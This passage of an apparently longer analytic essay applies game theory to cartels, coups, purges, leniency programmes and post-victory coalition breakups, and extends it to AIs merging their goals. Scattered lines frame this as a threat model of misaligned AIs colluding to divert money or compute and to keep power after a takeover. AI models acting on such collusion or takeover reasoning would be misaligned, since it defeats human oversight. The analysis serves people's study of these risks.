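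Levenstein and Suslow estimated how each practice was related to a cartel's yearly risk of breaking up without the authorities forcing it to. They counted a breakup as unforced if a member chose to confess in return for amnesty. Cartels with a compensation scheme had 0.14 times the risk of otherwise similar cartels without one. Cartels that had retaliated against a suspected cheat had about four times the risk of those that had not.

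These estimates depend on only about 30 breakups. A calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for the true ratio of 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation and 1.2 to 14 for retaliation. When Levenstein and Suslow accounted for how concentrated each industry was, which they could do for only 57 cartels, the ratio for retaliation fell to about 2.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

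The link between retaliation and breakup probably exists largely because cartels retaliate when they are already in trouble. Nearly every cartel threatened retaliation, but only 19% carried it out. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the cartels that retaliated were mostly those whose threats had failed. In the pipe industry, for example, prices in major markets fell by 20% after one firm refused the terms that the industry leader, ABB, proposed. A price war may still hasten a cartel's breakup by destroying profits and trust.

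Compensation schemes raise a different problem. Levenstein and Suslow recorded only whether a cartel had ever had a scheme, because their sources did not let them track each practice year by year, and a cartel that lasts longer has more time to set one up. Suppose schemes had no effect, cartels broke up at random after eight years on average, and each surviving cartel had the same chance of adopting a scheme every year, so that a third eventually had one. The adopters would have lasted about 13 years and the others about 5, so the adopters would seem to have only 0.4 times the risk of breaking up. The actual estimate is lower, but 0.4 is within the plausible range. This bias would disappear if cartels agreed on their schemes when they were founded, which many may have done.

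Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that cartels whose members already trust each other may also find it easier to agree on a compensation scheme. Compensation probably makes cartels last longer, because it removes much of the gain from cheating, but it likely reduces the risk of breakup by less than a factor of seven.

The risk of breakup was more than three times as high when a cartel included a firm that earned too little to cover its interest payments. This also fits the theory of repeated dealing, because a firm that may soon go bankrupt has little reason to protect future profits.

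### Small groups and borrowed institutions

Illegal agreements get harder to keep as the number of members grows. Suppose *n* equal firms share a monopoly's profit, and a firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one round, after which the cartel collapses and nobody profits. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile only if *δ*, the weight a firm gives next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.86 for seven and 0.97 for thirty-five. A larger group also has more pairs of members who might need to hold incriminating information about each other, with 21 pairs in a group of 7 and 1,275 in a group of 51.

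Groups can avoid part of this problem by recruiting relatives or neighbours, who are easy to find and whose conduct others already know. Prisoners who know each other can also do without a central authority. *Covenants without the Sword?* (Skarbek 2016) argues that the size and make-up of the prison population explain whether inmates control each other through ostracism or organised gangs. It compares prisons in Brazil, Bolivia, England, Scandinavia and California, but the comparison is not an experiment, and these prison systems differ in many other ways.

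Cartels with many members tend to rely on an outside organisation. Levenstein and Suslow found no relationship between the number of members and the risk of breakup, and a likely reason is that large cartels often worked through trade associations. When an association was actively involved, the risk that members would break up the cartel was about a fifth of the usual level, but the risk that the authorities would do so was 2.5 times the usual level, since an association keeps records and is easy to find. Associations therefore seem to improve enforcement but make cartels harder to hide.

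Large criminal organisations with their own lasting institutions exist, but they may be rare. Reuter and Paoli (2020) treat only five sets of groups as uncontroversial examples of organised crime: the American and Sicilian Cosa Nostra, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. Their list leaves out both the Camorra and the Russian mafia, so Campana and Varese's findings, which come from one group of each, may not apply to the organisations on it.

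Much of the enforcement also depends on institutions that the criminals did not build. Incriminating secrets work as threats only because police can act on them, the Mexican Mafia has power over dealers because the state sends dealers to jail, and cartels rely on customers and accountants. Cartel members also share profits that will continue next year if nobody cheats, while people who plot to seize power face the last-move problem. The lifespan of a typical cartel may therefore be a better guide to how long misaligned AIs could keep secretly diverting money or computing time together than to whether they could stay united while trying to seize power.

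## Why winning coalitions split after victory

When a coalition defeats its opponent, its members no longer have a common enemy and may quarrel over what they won. The last-move problem explains why their reputations may no longer restrain them, but not why they would fight over a prize they could divide peacefully.

### The ally who is losing strength

Suppose A and B have won and hold a prize of 120. If they fought over it now, each would win half the time and lose 10 either way, so fighting would be worth 0.5 × 120 − 10 = 50 to each, less than the 60 each would get from an equal split. But A has taken over most of the defeated army, and once it has trained these soldiers, B will win only one fight in six. Fighting will then be worth 120/6 − 10 = 10 to B, so A will have little reason to leave B more than that.

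Unless A can bind itself now to leave B at least 50, B does best to fight at once. A will later be able to get 100 − 10 = 90 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 90 then, and B can keep at most 30 however well it bargains. A would also gain from a binding deal, because it could leave B 50 and keep 70, while fighting now is worth only 50 to it.

Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could get by fighting grows by more than both sides together would save by keeping the peace. Here the amount A could get by fighting grows by 40, and peace saves only 20. If B still had a 40% chance of winning after A grew stronger, that amount would grow by only 12, and A could credibly promise B up to 58.

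Victors may also fight when their strengths are not about to change. If a surprise attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of winning, attacking is worth 62 to either victor, and no division of 120 gives both of them that much. The cost of guarding against each other can also lead them to fight. If A and B would each keep 60 in peace but must each spend 15 on guarding for as long as both survive, peace is worth only 45 to each. A fight is worth 50 to each, because the winner would have nobody left to guard against.

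The prize itself may make its holder stronger. Powell discusses a model Fearon used to show that states can bargain over such prizes without fighting, as long as small concessions change their strength only slightly. If a small concession changes strength a lot, war can follow. Victors should therefore find it easier to divide farmland than a fortress or the command of an army.

### How often winners fight each other

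Wars between former partners are common. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021) examined 26 coalitions that had won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later fought each other. Most pairs of partners may have stayed at peace even in those 12, because a coalition counted if just one pair fought.

Phillips and Wolford found that former partners were more likely to go to war when the balance of power within the coalition was shifting, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. Their model explains why a strong loser can help keep the peace. Suppose A and B are dividing 120, and A is growing stronger. If they fight, the defeated enemy has an even chance of recovering and taking everything from the winner, so a fight now is worth only 20 to B. Once A is stronger, a fight will be worth 40 to A and 0 to B, so both will prefer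 any division that gives B between 0 and 80. If they split the difference, B gets 40 and has no reason to attack now. Without the enemy, B would later have to settle for between 10 and 30, which is less than it could expect from fighting now.

The historical pattern fits this account but is only a correlation. Victors who leave an enemy strong may do so because they trust each other, or because they fought a limited war that left little to quarrel about.

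Some quarrels over the peace begin with the promises that brought the coalition together. Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions* treats military cooperation as a transaction in which partners expect compensation for the burdens and risks they take on. Compensation can be money, influence over the spoils or a say in strategy. In the First World War, Britain and France clashed over territory and casualties while they were still fighting Germany on the Western Front. A share of the spoils is especially weak compensation, because the partner has to fight before it can collect.

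### The Balkan League, 1912–13

In March 1912, Serbia and Bulgaria secretly agreed on how to divide Ottoman Macedonia, leaving part of it for the Russian tsar to award. Greece and Montenegro joined them, and in the war that began that October the four drove the Ottomans out of almost all their European territory. Serbia had hoped for a coast on the Adriatic, but Austria-Hungary and other powers insisted on an independent Albania there. Serbia then demanded more of Macedonia than the treaty gave it, and its army already held the land.

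This was mainly a commitment problem. Serbia had accepted terms on paper, but Bulgaria could not enforce them, and the tsar did not settle the dispute in time. Bulgaria's position was also getting worse. Its peasant soldiers wanted to go home for the harvest, and on 1 June 1913 Serbia and Greece allied against it. Four weeks later, Bulgaria attacked them both, much as B does when it expects to grow weaker.

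But Bulgaria also misjudged its chances, and some of its leaders may have wanted only to strengthen their claim before the tsar ruled on it. Romania and the Ottomans joined the war against it, and within about six weeks it had lost most of its gains. After their defeat, the Ottomans no longer frightened the victors enough to keep them together, but they could still profit when the victors fought each other.

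Leaders on both sides also faced nationalists at home who regarded concessions over Macedonia as treason. Powell shows that such pressure can cause a war that benefits neither country. Suppose a leader can accept a settlement worth 60 to his country or fight a war with an even chance of winning 100, so that the war is worth 50 on average. He has a 40% chance of staying in power after the settlement and an 80% chance after a victory. If he values gains only while he is in power, the settlement is worth 24 to him and the war 40. He would accept the settlement if his rivals could commit to not overthrowing him for it, but they can't make binding promises either.

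### The Congress of Vienna, 1814–15

The powers that had defeated Napoleon nearly split while negotiating the peace. Russia occupied most of Poland and wanted to keep it, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony, whose king had stayed too long on Napoleon's side. Prussia threatened war. On 3 January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France, their recent enemy, against Russia and Prussia.

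The obstacle seems to have been private information, because neither side knew how much the other would fight for. Once Prussia and Russia saw that Britain and Austria would resist, the four reached a deal within weeks. Prussia took about two-fifths of Saxony's people, and Russia gave up part of its Polish claims. Disagreement about what the disputed territories were worth would have made a deal harder, so a committee had already counted their inhabitants, which let the powers compensate each other in numbers of people.

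These winners stayed together. They fought Napoleon again when he returned in March 1815. That November they promised to act jointly against France for twenty years, and they kept an army of occupation there until 1818. No two of the four went to war with each other until 1854, when Britain fought Russia.

France was probably one reason the four victors stayed at peace, since it remained strong enough to punish a quarrel among them, as Phillips and Wolford's findings would suggest. The four had also just fought two decades of ruinous war, and none of them was about to become much stronger than the others. Fear of France can't explain the whole peace, because it faded long before the Crimean War began in 1854. That war also shows that any count of broken coalitions depends heavily on how many years after victory it covers.

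### The wartime alliance after 1945

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together and were rivals within two years. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin agreed to free elections in Poland. Soviet troops occupied the country, and the communists falsified the elections held in January 1947.

This looks like a conflict of interest that vague wording had hidden during the war. Stalin wanted a friendly government in Poland, through which Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and a freely elected one would probably have been hostile to him. But Finland kept its elected government while accommodating Soviet security demands, so compromise was possible in at least one country. So part of the trouble in Poland may have been that no Polish government could convince Stalin it would stay friendly after his army left.

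Germany posed a clearer commitment problem. A united Germany might have joined either side and made it much stronger, and neither side could promise that this would not happen. By 1949 each side had set up a separate German state in the zones it already controlled, which required little trust between them.

American leaders could also foresee that the Soviet Union would grow stronger once it had nuclear weapons, which by Powell's reasoning gave the United States a motive to attack first. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower considered a related motive, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive America to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States did not attack, probably in large part because of the destruction it expected. By Powell's calculation, if war would destroy half the prize, even a country that expected to go from certain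 victory to certain defeat would not gain by attacking.

The rivals fought in other countries instead. Wolford traces the wars in Korea and Vietnam to the break-up of the 1945 coalition. The United States, Britain and France stayed allies. They had broadly similar aims for Europe, and all three feared the Soviet Union.

### Purges that stop at a stable core

Politicians who seize power together must then share it, with no court to enforce their agreements. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in 2008, and *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) explains and extends their work. In the model, each member of a ruling group gets a share of the benefits in proportion to their power. Any subgroup with more power than all the other members combined can eliminate them. The survivors may then purge each other in the same way, and nobody can make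 a binding promise not to.

Suppose three rulers have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive. If there is also a fourth ruler with power 10, the other three can eliminate him, since their combined power is 12, and they know they will then be safe from each other. Purges stop when any further purge would need the help of someone who would be eliminated after it, because that person refuses to take part.

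In this model, members never help with a purge that leads to their own, but in real purges some have. After Lenin's death in 1924, Stalin sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev. In 1929 and 1930 he expelled Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky from the Politburo, the party's leading committee. His early partners may have underestimated him, since few observers in 1924 would have called him the Politburo's most powerful member.

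Another explanation, from Polborn and Polborn, is that fights have uncertain results. In their model, the stronger side usually wins but may lose. Suppose the rulers again have power 3, 4 and 5, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power. The rulers with 4 and 5 together have a 90% chance of eliminating the one with 3. The ruler with 4 would then have a 39% chance of beating his partner, so joining the attack gives him a 35% chance of ending up with everything, compared with a third of the benefits if everyone stayed at peace. He therefore joins, although he knows his partner will turn on him and probably win.

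Once a fight starts in this model, it almost always ends with one ruler in control, because two rulers of unequal power never leave each other alone. Peace among three rulers lasts only if they differ substantially in power and the results of fights are neither too random nor too predictable.

A ruler can also make his commitment to an alliance credible by destroying some of his own power, as in work by Fan (2019) that Polborn and Polborn cite. In the original model, if the ruler with 5 gives up 1, he and the ruler with 4 are equals. They can eliminate the third, and neither can then eliminate the other. Each ends up with half of the benefits, compared with 42% and 33% before. But the arrangement lasts only as long as they remain exactly equal, and a ruler who can secretly regain the power he gave up could then eliminate his partner. AIs would have to solve this problem to arrange for each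 of them to keep power after a takeover.

### Coalitions that never form

A potential ally who expects to lose out after victory may refuse to join a coalition. Suppose B gets 30 by staying out of A's plot and nothing if it joins and the plot fails. If B could count on getting 60 after a victory, it would join whenever it thought the plot had more than a 50% chance of success. If B expects to have to fight A right after winning, victory is worth only 50 to it, so it would join only if it thought the chance was above 60%. If B expects A to become stronger before it can react, victory is worth only 10, and B should refuse even if success is certain.

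Allies who do join may hold back. B has less reason to risk its soldiers for a prize it expects to lose, and it will need them later to fight A. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), allies who had beaten a joint enemy could share the winnings peacefully or fight over them. They were more likely to fight if the peaceful split was unequal, and the expectation of such a fight made the alliance less successful against the enemy. Letting members make nonbinding declarations that they would not attack each other did not make them more likely to settle peacefully.

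The weakest ruler may still join a war despite fearing betrayal. Suppose, in the example of the rulers with 3, 4 and 5, that a side twice as strong as its opponent wins 97% of the time. No two rulers would then agree to attack the third, but the ruler with 4 can attack the strongest on his own. Once he does, the weakest has about a 10% chance of ending up in control if he stays out and 16% if he joins the attacker, so he joins, although he would have kept 25% of the benefits if nobody had attacked. Polborn and Polborn suggest that the First World War may have begun in a similar way, with Serbia and Austria starting a war that Russia and Germany would not have chosen but entered once it had begun.

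## How rulers and authorities break conspiracies

A ruler can divide conspirators before they win, rather than waiting for them to quarrel over the spoils. He can pay one to betray the rest or make each wonder whether another already has.

### The price of an informer

Suppose A and B have found a remedy, such as a hostage, that makes each prefer loyalty as long as the other is loyal. B thinks A will stay loyal with probability *p*. If B stays loyal, it gets 60 if A does too and 0 otherwise, so loyalty is worth 60*p* on average. The ruler now offers B a guaranteed reward for exposing the plot. B will take it if the reward, minus anything B would forfeit by informing, is more than 60*p*. If B is 70% sure of A, this net reward must be above 42. If B is 98% sure, it must be above about 59. A net reward of 50 would therefore be enough in the first case but not in the second.

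The ruler can also create the doubt himself by making the offer public. If each ally knows that the other can have 50 for informing, each should stay loyal only if it is at least 83% sure that the other will. Even if B is certain that A has no wish to betray it, B should inform if it suspects that A is only 80% sure of B's loyalty, because it should then expect A to take the money. B would inform even if A were in fact 99% sure, as long as B believed the figure was 80%.

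The ruler also has a commitment problem, because once he knows the names he no longer needs the informer. If B thinks there is only an even chance that the ruler will pay, the ruler has to offer more than 84 to outweigh loyalty worth 42 to B. A ruler who expects to need other informers later has a reason to pay the first one.

### Coup-proofing

Rulers have most to fear from a coup, in which a small group inside the state, usually army officers, seizes power quickly and relies on everyone else to accept it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, about half of them successful. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad took power and kept it until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979, stayed in office after losing the Gulf War in 1991. The paper examines how the Syrian, Iraqi and Saudi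 regimes protected themselves from coups.

All three gave the posts that a coup would need to people with a special tie to the ruler. Saddam's party kept files on every member's tribe, which helped him decide whom to promote, and he married two of his daughters to senior officials. Asad relied on his fellow Alawites, a religious minority. But trusted groups are often too small to run a country. Alawites were 12% of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, that would have supplied about 14 members for every 1,000 Syrians. Northern Ireland needed up to 20 per 1,000 people during its conflict. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population.

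Rulers therefore also depend on people they trust less, and they try to stop these people from trusting one another. Many rulers move officers from post to post before they can learn which colleagues and soldiers would follow them. All three regimes kept a parallel army outside the normal chain of command. Such an army only has to fight whatever units could reach the capital, not win a civil war against the regular army. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army in distant military cities near the borders and placed much of its National Guard between those cities and the capital. The Guard recruits from the tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder when some of his warriors revolted in 1929.

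A parallel army can become a threat too. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade in 1980 to 28 during the war with Iran, too many for Saddam to fill from his home town. After 1991 he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one. In Syria, Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of four brigades around Damascus. After falling ill in 1983, Asad came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him, and he brought in other elite units to counter Rifaat's. The two sides faced each other in the capital for weeks in early 1984 before Rifaat gave way, and he later went into exile.

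Rulers divide their security services for the same reason. In 1973, Iraq's only security chief nearly overthrew the government despite poor planning and little support. Iraq then created several agencies that watched the army, the public and one another. An officer who hears a colleague complain about the ruler can't easily tell whether the colleague is a plotter or is testing him for one of these agencies.

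Rulers sometimes keep their own agents loyal with the bond that Campana and Varese found among criminals. Iraqi security men had taken part in so much cruelty that they could not expect mercy if they changed sides. A journalist reported that when Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

Quinlivan argues that even good military training can discourage coups. Skilled officers know how much force they would need to defeat a parallel army, so they try to recruit more units, and each additional conversation may expose the plot. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, one informer is enough to ruin it, and each commander's chance of informing is independent of the others'. A commander who is 98% sure of each of the other nine is only 83% sure of all of them, so his loyalty is worth 50 instead of 59.

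### Fewer successes, but not fewer attempts

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases illustrate coup-proofing but can't show how often it works. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, drew on data from many countries to study counterbalancing, in which rulers use other security forces to check the regular army. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers did this, but they were no rarer. Attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

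De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. Counterbalancing seems to have worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. A presidential guard threatens whoever governs next, so its members can expect successful plotters to disband it. In such cases the ruler survives because the plotters can't make a credible promise to soldiers outside the plot.

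It is less clear that new forces provoke coups. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, notes that she could not rule out the reverse, that rulers create new forces when they already fear a coup. The type of force may also matter. In her data, new militias and intelligence services preceded more attempts, but presidential guards and militarised police had no significant link to them. Either way, a second force makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war, because the plotters meet armed resistance.

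Other researchers disagree about how much coup-proofing achieves. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, a global study covering 1961 to 2000, found that counterbalancing and generous military budgets were effective. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but that a ruler's risk did not fall the longer he stayed in office. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best precaution depends on who is plotting, since senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities. If they are right, studies that count all coups together could easily reach different answers. De Bruin's finding on coup success seems firmer than any finding on attempts, because attempts that rulers stop early may never become public.

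### Backing the likely winner

When a coup begins, most officers belong neither to the plot nor to a force created to stop it. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh asked how these officers choose a side. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, most of the officers he spoke to said their political beliefs had little to do with it. Their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers led them to support whichever side was more likely to win.

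Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others do. Using a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, he tested the common views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. He found that neither explained the results well. According to Sutton's review of his book, Singh also drew on many interviews with participants and bystanders in Ghana.

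Suppose a garrison commander gets a payoff of 60 if he joins a coup that succeeds, 40 if he stays loyal and the ruler survives, and 0 if he picks the losing side. He should join if he thinks the coup has more than a 40% chance of succeeding. Even if every commander wants the ruler gone, each will stay loyal if he expects the others to, because he will then put the chance below 40%. The same commanders would all join if they expected one another to join.

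Plotters therefore need to convince officers that other officers already think the coup has won. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh's argument relies on common knowledge. Plotters often go first to the radio station because a broadcast creates common knowledge, while a commander who receives a private message doesn't know what the others have heard. One of Singh's cases is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. Its leaders controlled state television, but viewers saw their figurehead's hands shaking at a press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Officers could see that the outcome was in doubt and that everyone else could see it too.

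Singh's view is hard to reconcile fully with De Bruin's, because a guard that expects to be disbanded has a reason to fight even for the side that is probably losing. But the two explanations may work together. If one force is sure to resist, every other commander will think the coup less likely to succeed, and some who would have joined will stay out.

### Divide and rule

Some rulers keep their subjects from ever proposing a revolt. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, asked how rulers who make nearly everyone poorer stay in power when their subjects could remove them by acting together. In their model, two groups of producers must both agree to depose the ruler. After one group proposes this, the ruler can change the taxes before the other group answers.

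A simplified example shows how this protects the ruler. Suppose A and B each earn 100 a year and the ruler takes 60 from each. If they depose him, each keeps the full 100 from then on. A proposes a revolt, and the ruler responds by confiscating everything A earns this year and offering it to B, while also letting B keep all of its own income this year. B gets 200 this year and 40 in each later year if it sides with the ruler, or 100 every year if it joins A. Siding with the ruler therefore gains B 100 now but loses it 60 in each later year. If B values each year's income at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's, it sides with the ruler when 60*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is less than 100, which means *δ* is below 0.625.

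A can foresee this, so it makes no proposal, since one would cost it a year's income and change nothing. B keeps quiet for the same reason, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe. An outside observer would see two groups putting up with a bad ruler, without any bribery or punishment to explain it.

In the model, rulers find this easier when they have money from natural resources or foreign aid, and when their opponents are short-sighted. With an extra 40 from oil, the ruler in the example could buy off B at any *δ* up to 0.7. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier illustrate the argument with Mobutu's rule in Zaire and Trujillo's in the Dominican Republic. Such cases can't show how common the strategy is, because it leaves few traces when it works.

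A binding agreement between A and B would defeat the ruler. If *δ* is 0.5, B gains 100 by accepting the ruler's offer and loses 60 in later income, so B would refuse if accepting also meant forfeiting a hostage worth more than 40. The model also assumes that the ruler can carry out whatever taxes he announces. If B doubted that A's money would arrive, the ruler would have to offer more.

### Leniency for the first to confess

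Authorities that can punish conspirators may not have to pay informers. Suppose two firms are fixing prices. Each gains 60 if both keep quiet but pays a fine of 100 if only the other confesses, while a firm that confesses first goes free with nothing. If a firm thinks its partner will keep quiet with probability *p*, keeping quiet is worth 60*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is negative when *p* is below 0.625, so the firm will then confess in exchange for a pardon alone. Raising the fine to 300 raises this threshold to about 0.83, so heavier fines make the pardon more tempting at no cost to the authorities.

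The United States has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978. At first prosecutors granted it at their discretion, and only about one firm a year applied. In 1993 the Justice Department made it automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began. It also offered leniency in some cases after an investigation had started, and extended it to executives who cooperated. Officials later reported more than one application a month. The automatic rule probably helped because firms no longer had to guess whether prosecutors would reward a confession.

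More confessions do not prove that there are fewer cartels, since there could be more cartels to confess to. Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels were significantly more likely to break up after 1995, whether or not the authorities were the cause. But authorities also began to pursue international cartels much harder at about that time. A turning point was the lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal-feed additive. It collapsed in 1995 after Mark Whitacre, an executive at its member Archer Daniels Midland, helped the FBI to investigate. By 2009 the Justice Department could report more than $2 billion in criminal fines and 162 years of jail sentences over three years. Cartel members after 1995 therefore had more reason to fear punishment, as well as an easier way out.

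In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller tried to separate detection from deterrence using 20 years of American prosecutions. If leniency for firms that confess works, discoveries should jump when it begins, as existing cartels are exposed, and then fall below their old level because fewer cartels form. The record fits this pattern, and Miller estimated that leniency cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. These estimates depend on a model because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never found.

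The European Commission adopted its first leniency rules in 1996, but they left firms uncertain how much their fines would fall. In 2002 it promised full immunity to the first firm that gave it enough evidence to act. Later firms with useful evidence can still have their fines cut, by 30–50% for the first of them and by less for the rest. By the end of 2005 the Commission had received 167 applications under the new rules, 87 of them for immunity.

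Economists dispute whether partial reductions of this kind can help cartels. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo (2003), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, pointed out that they make convictions more likely but reduce the fine for each one. Suppose a cartel of seven firms has a 30% chance of being investigated, an investigation leads to a conviction two times in three, and each convicted firm is fined 100. Each firm expects to lose 20. If any firm can halve its fine by confessing after an investigation opens, all seven will confess and each expects to lose only 15, so the programme makes it cheaper to join a cartel. If only the first to confess pays nothing and the other six pay in full, each expects to lose about 26. Motta and Polo still favoured leniency where an authority has few investigators, because it lets the authority prosecute more cases.

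Leniency toward informers can also help criminals enforce their agreements. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo, 2006) makes this argument about bribery and other illegal trades. Suppose a businessman bribes an official for a permit that will bring him 60 after he has paid. If nobody talks, each has a 20% chance of a fine of 100. If the official keeps the bribe and withholds the permit, the businessman can report him only by accepting a certain fine of 100 himself, so he would keep quiet. Knowing this, he doesn't pay the bribe. Now suppose the law cuts an informer's fine to 10. A cheated businessman would report the official, because a fine of 10 is less than the expected fine of 20 if he stays silent. The official foresees this and hands over the permit. The businessman then keeps quiet, because he expects to gain 40 that way, the permit's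 60 minus the expected fine of 20. To break up the deal, the law would have to offer informers a reward of more than 40 as well as a pardon.

This danger seems more serious for a single bribe than for a cartel, whose members already have a reason to keep their agreement because it protects their future profits. The danger is also a reason to give the first informer much more than the others, and to pay him if a pardon is not enough to make him inform.

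### What trust is worth to conspirators

Trust matters more in larger conspiracies. If the ten commanders were each only 70% sure of each of the others, each would see only a 4% chance that all nine others were loyal, and a reward of 3 would buy him, compared with 50 if they were 98% sure. These figures assume that doubts about different members are independent. If the plotters all grew up together or all fear the same spy, their doubts will tend to be right or wrong together, and the reward needed to buy a member of a large group will be higher.

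Nobody recorded how much Iraqi and Syrian officers trusted each other, but their rulers gave up a great deal to keep that trust low. Quinlivan judged that Iraq and Syria could not use their full military strength while they diverted resources to protecting their regimes. Saddam and Asad both risked fighting foreign wars with weakened armies, evidently because they feared their own officers more than foreign enemies.

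Trust alone would not have made those officers safe, because a reward above 60 buys even an ally who is certain of his partner.

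## Merging companies, states and AI values

Once two parties have merged into one agent, a ruler can't pay one to betray the other. Companies and states have merged partly to avoid the trouble of keeping agreements with each other. Some AI researchers think AIs could go further, by merging their goals as well as their property.

### Trade or merge

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. The computer engineer Wei Dai compared the costs of each in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online mailing list. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. A merger avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when people acting for others pursue their own aims. For example, a manager might hire staff he doesn't need because a bigger department brings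 him more pay.

Dai argued that two AIs could merge without these agency costs. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and give it all their information and property. The new AI would have no aims that could conflict with the compromise. The two AIs would each have to check it only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. Minds that can rewrite themselves could instead all adopt the compromise goal, with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. Dai noted that these mergers might stop when only two groups remained, since no third party would be left. He later argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

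Suppose A and B merge into an agent that gives half its weight to each ally's payoff. It scores mutual loyalty at 60, betrayal by one ally at 45 and mutual betrayal at 30, so it chooses mutual loyalty. But if it gave B more than two-thirds of the weight, it would prefer that B betray A, which gives B 90 and A nothing. Merging removes the temptation to break the agreement, but A and B still have to agree on the weights.

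### Choosing the weights

Suppose the merged agent controls 100 units of some resource, each worth 2 to A's goal and 1 to B's. If A's goal gets *x* units and B's gets the rest, equal weights give a score of 0.5 × 2*x* + 0.5 × (100 − *x*) = 50 + 0.5*x*. The score is highest when *x* is 100, so A gets everything. B would never agree to that, and changing the weights doesn't produce a compromise. The agent gives everything to A if A's weight is above one-third and everything to B if it is below. At exactly one-third, every division scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer one.

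The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. His bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product is 2*x*(100 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 50, so each goal gets half the resource. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains. If B multiplied all its numbers by ten, equal weights would give everything to B, but Nash's rule would still give 50 to each. This matters for AIs because there may be no common scale for comparing gains to two very different goals.

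The result depends on what each side could get alone. If A could secure 40 units by itself and B none, Nash's rule would give A those 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70. A would therefore like B to believe that A could get 40 alone, whether or not this is true. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a mathematical study of two parties who share one machine, the AI researcher Andrew Critch lists this temptation to exaggerate among the problems that a theory of such bargains still has to solve. Merging does not remove this private information problem, because the parties have to settle the terms while they are still separate.

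Weighted sums work better when each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose *x* units are worth 2√*x* to A, and the remaining units are worth √(100 − *x*) to B. Equal weights then give A 80 units and B 20. Weights of one-third for A and two-thirds for B give each of them 50, the same division as Nash's rule. So the parties can bargain first and then choose weights that reproduce the bargain. In cases like the first one, where no weights reproduce it, Critch suggests altering the parties' goals very slightly so that some do.

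### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights can also fail when A and B have different beliefs. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show a red tint on the cake, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Both prefer this bet to splitting the cake, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it instead of 20. But a robot with fixed weights won't carry out the bet, because the tint doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the cake. With equal weights, it always splits the cake.

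Critch proved what a machine must do if no other plan is to be better for both parties. It must judge each party's gains by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift its weights toward whoever predicted its observations better. After observations *o*, it maximises

*w*<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) × (A's expected gain) + *w*<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>(*o*) × (B's expected gain),

where *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the starting weights, and P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) and P<sub>B</sub>(*o*) are the probabilities that A and B gave to those observations. If A and B always agree on the probabilities, the weights keep their starting ratio. This is the weighted sum that John Harsanyi recommended for groups, and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the paper, describes the new result as an extension of it.

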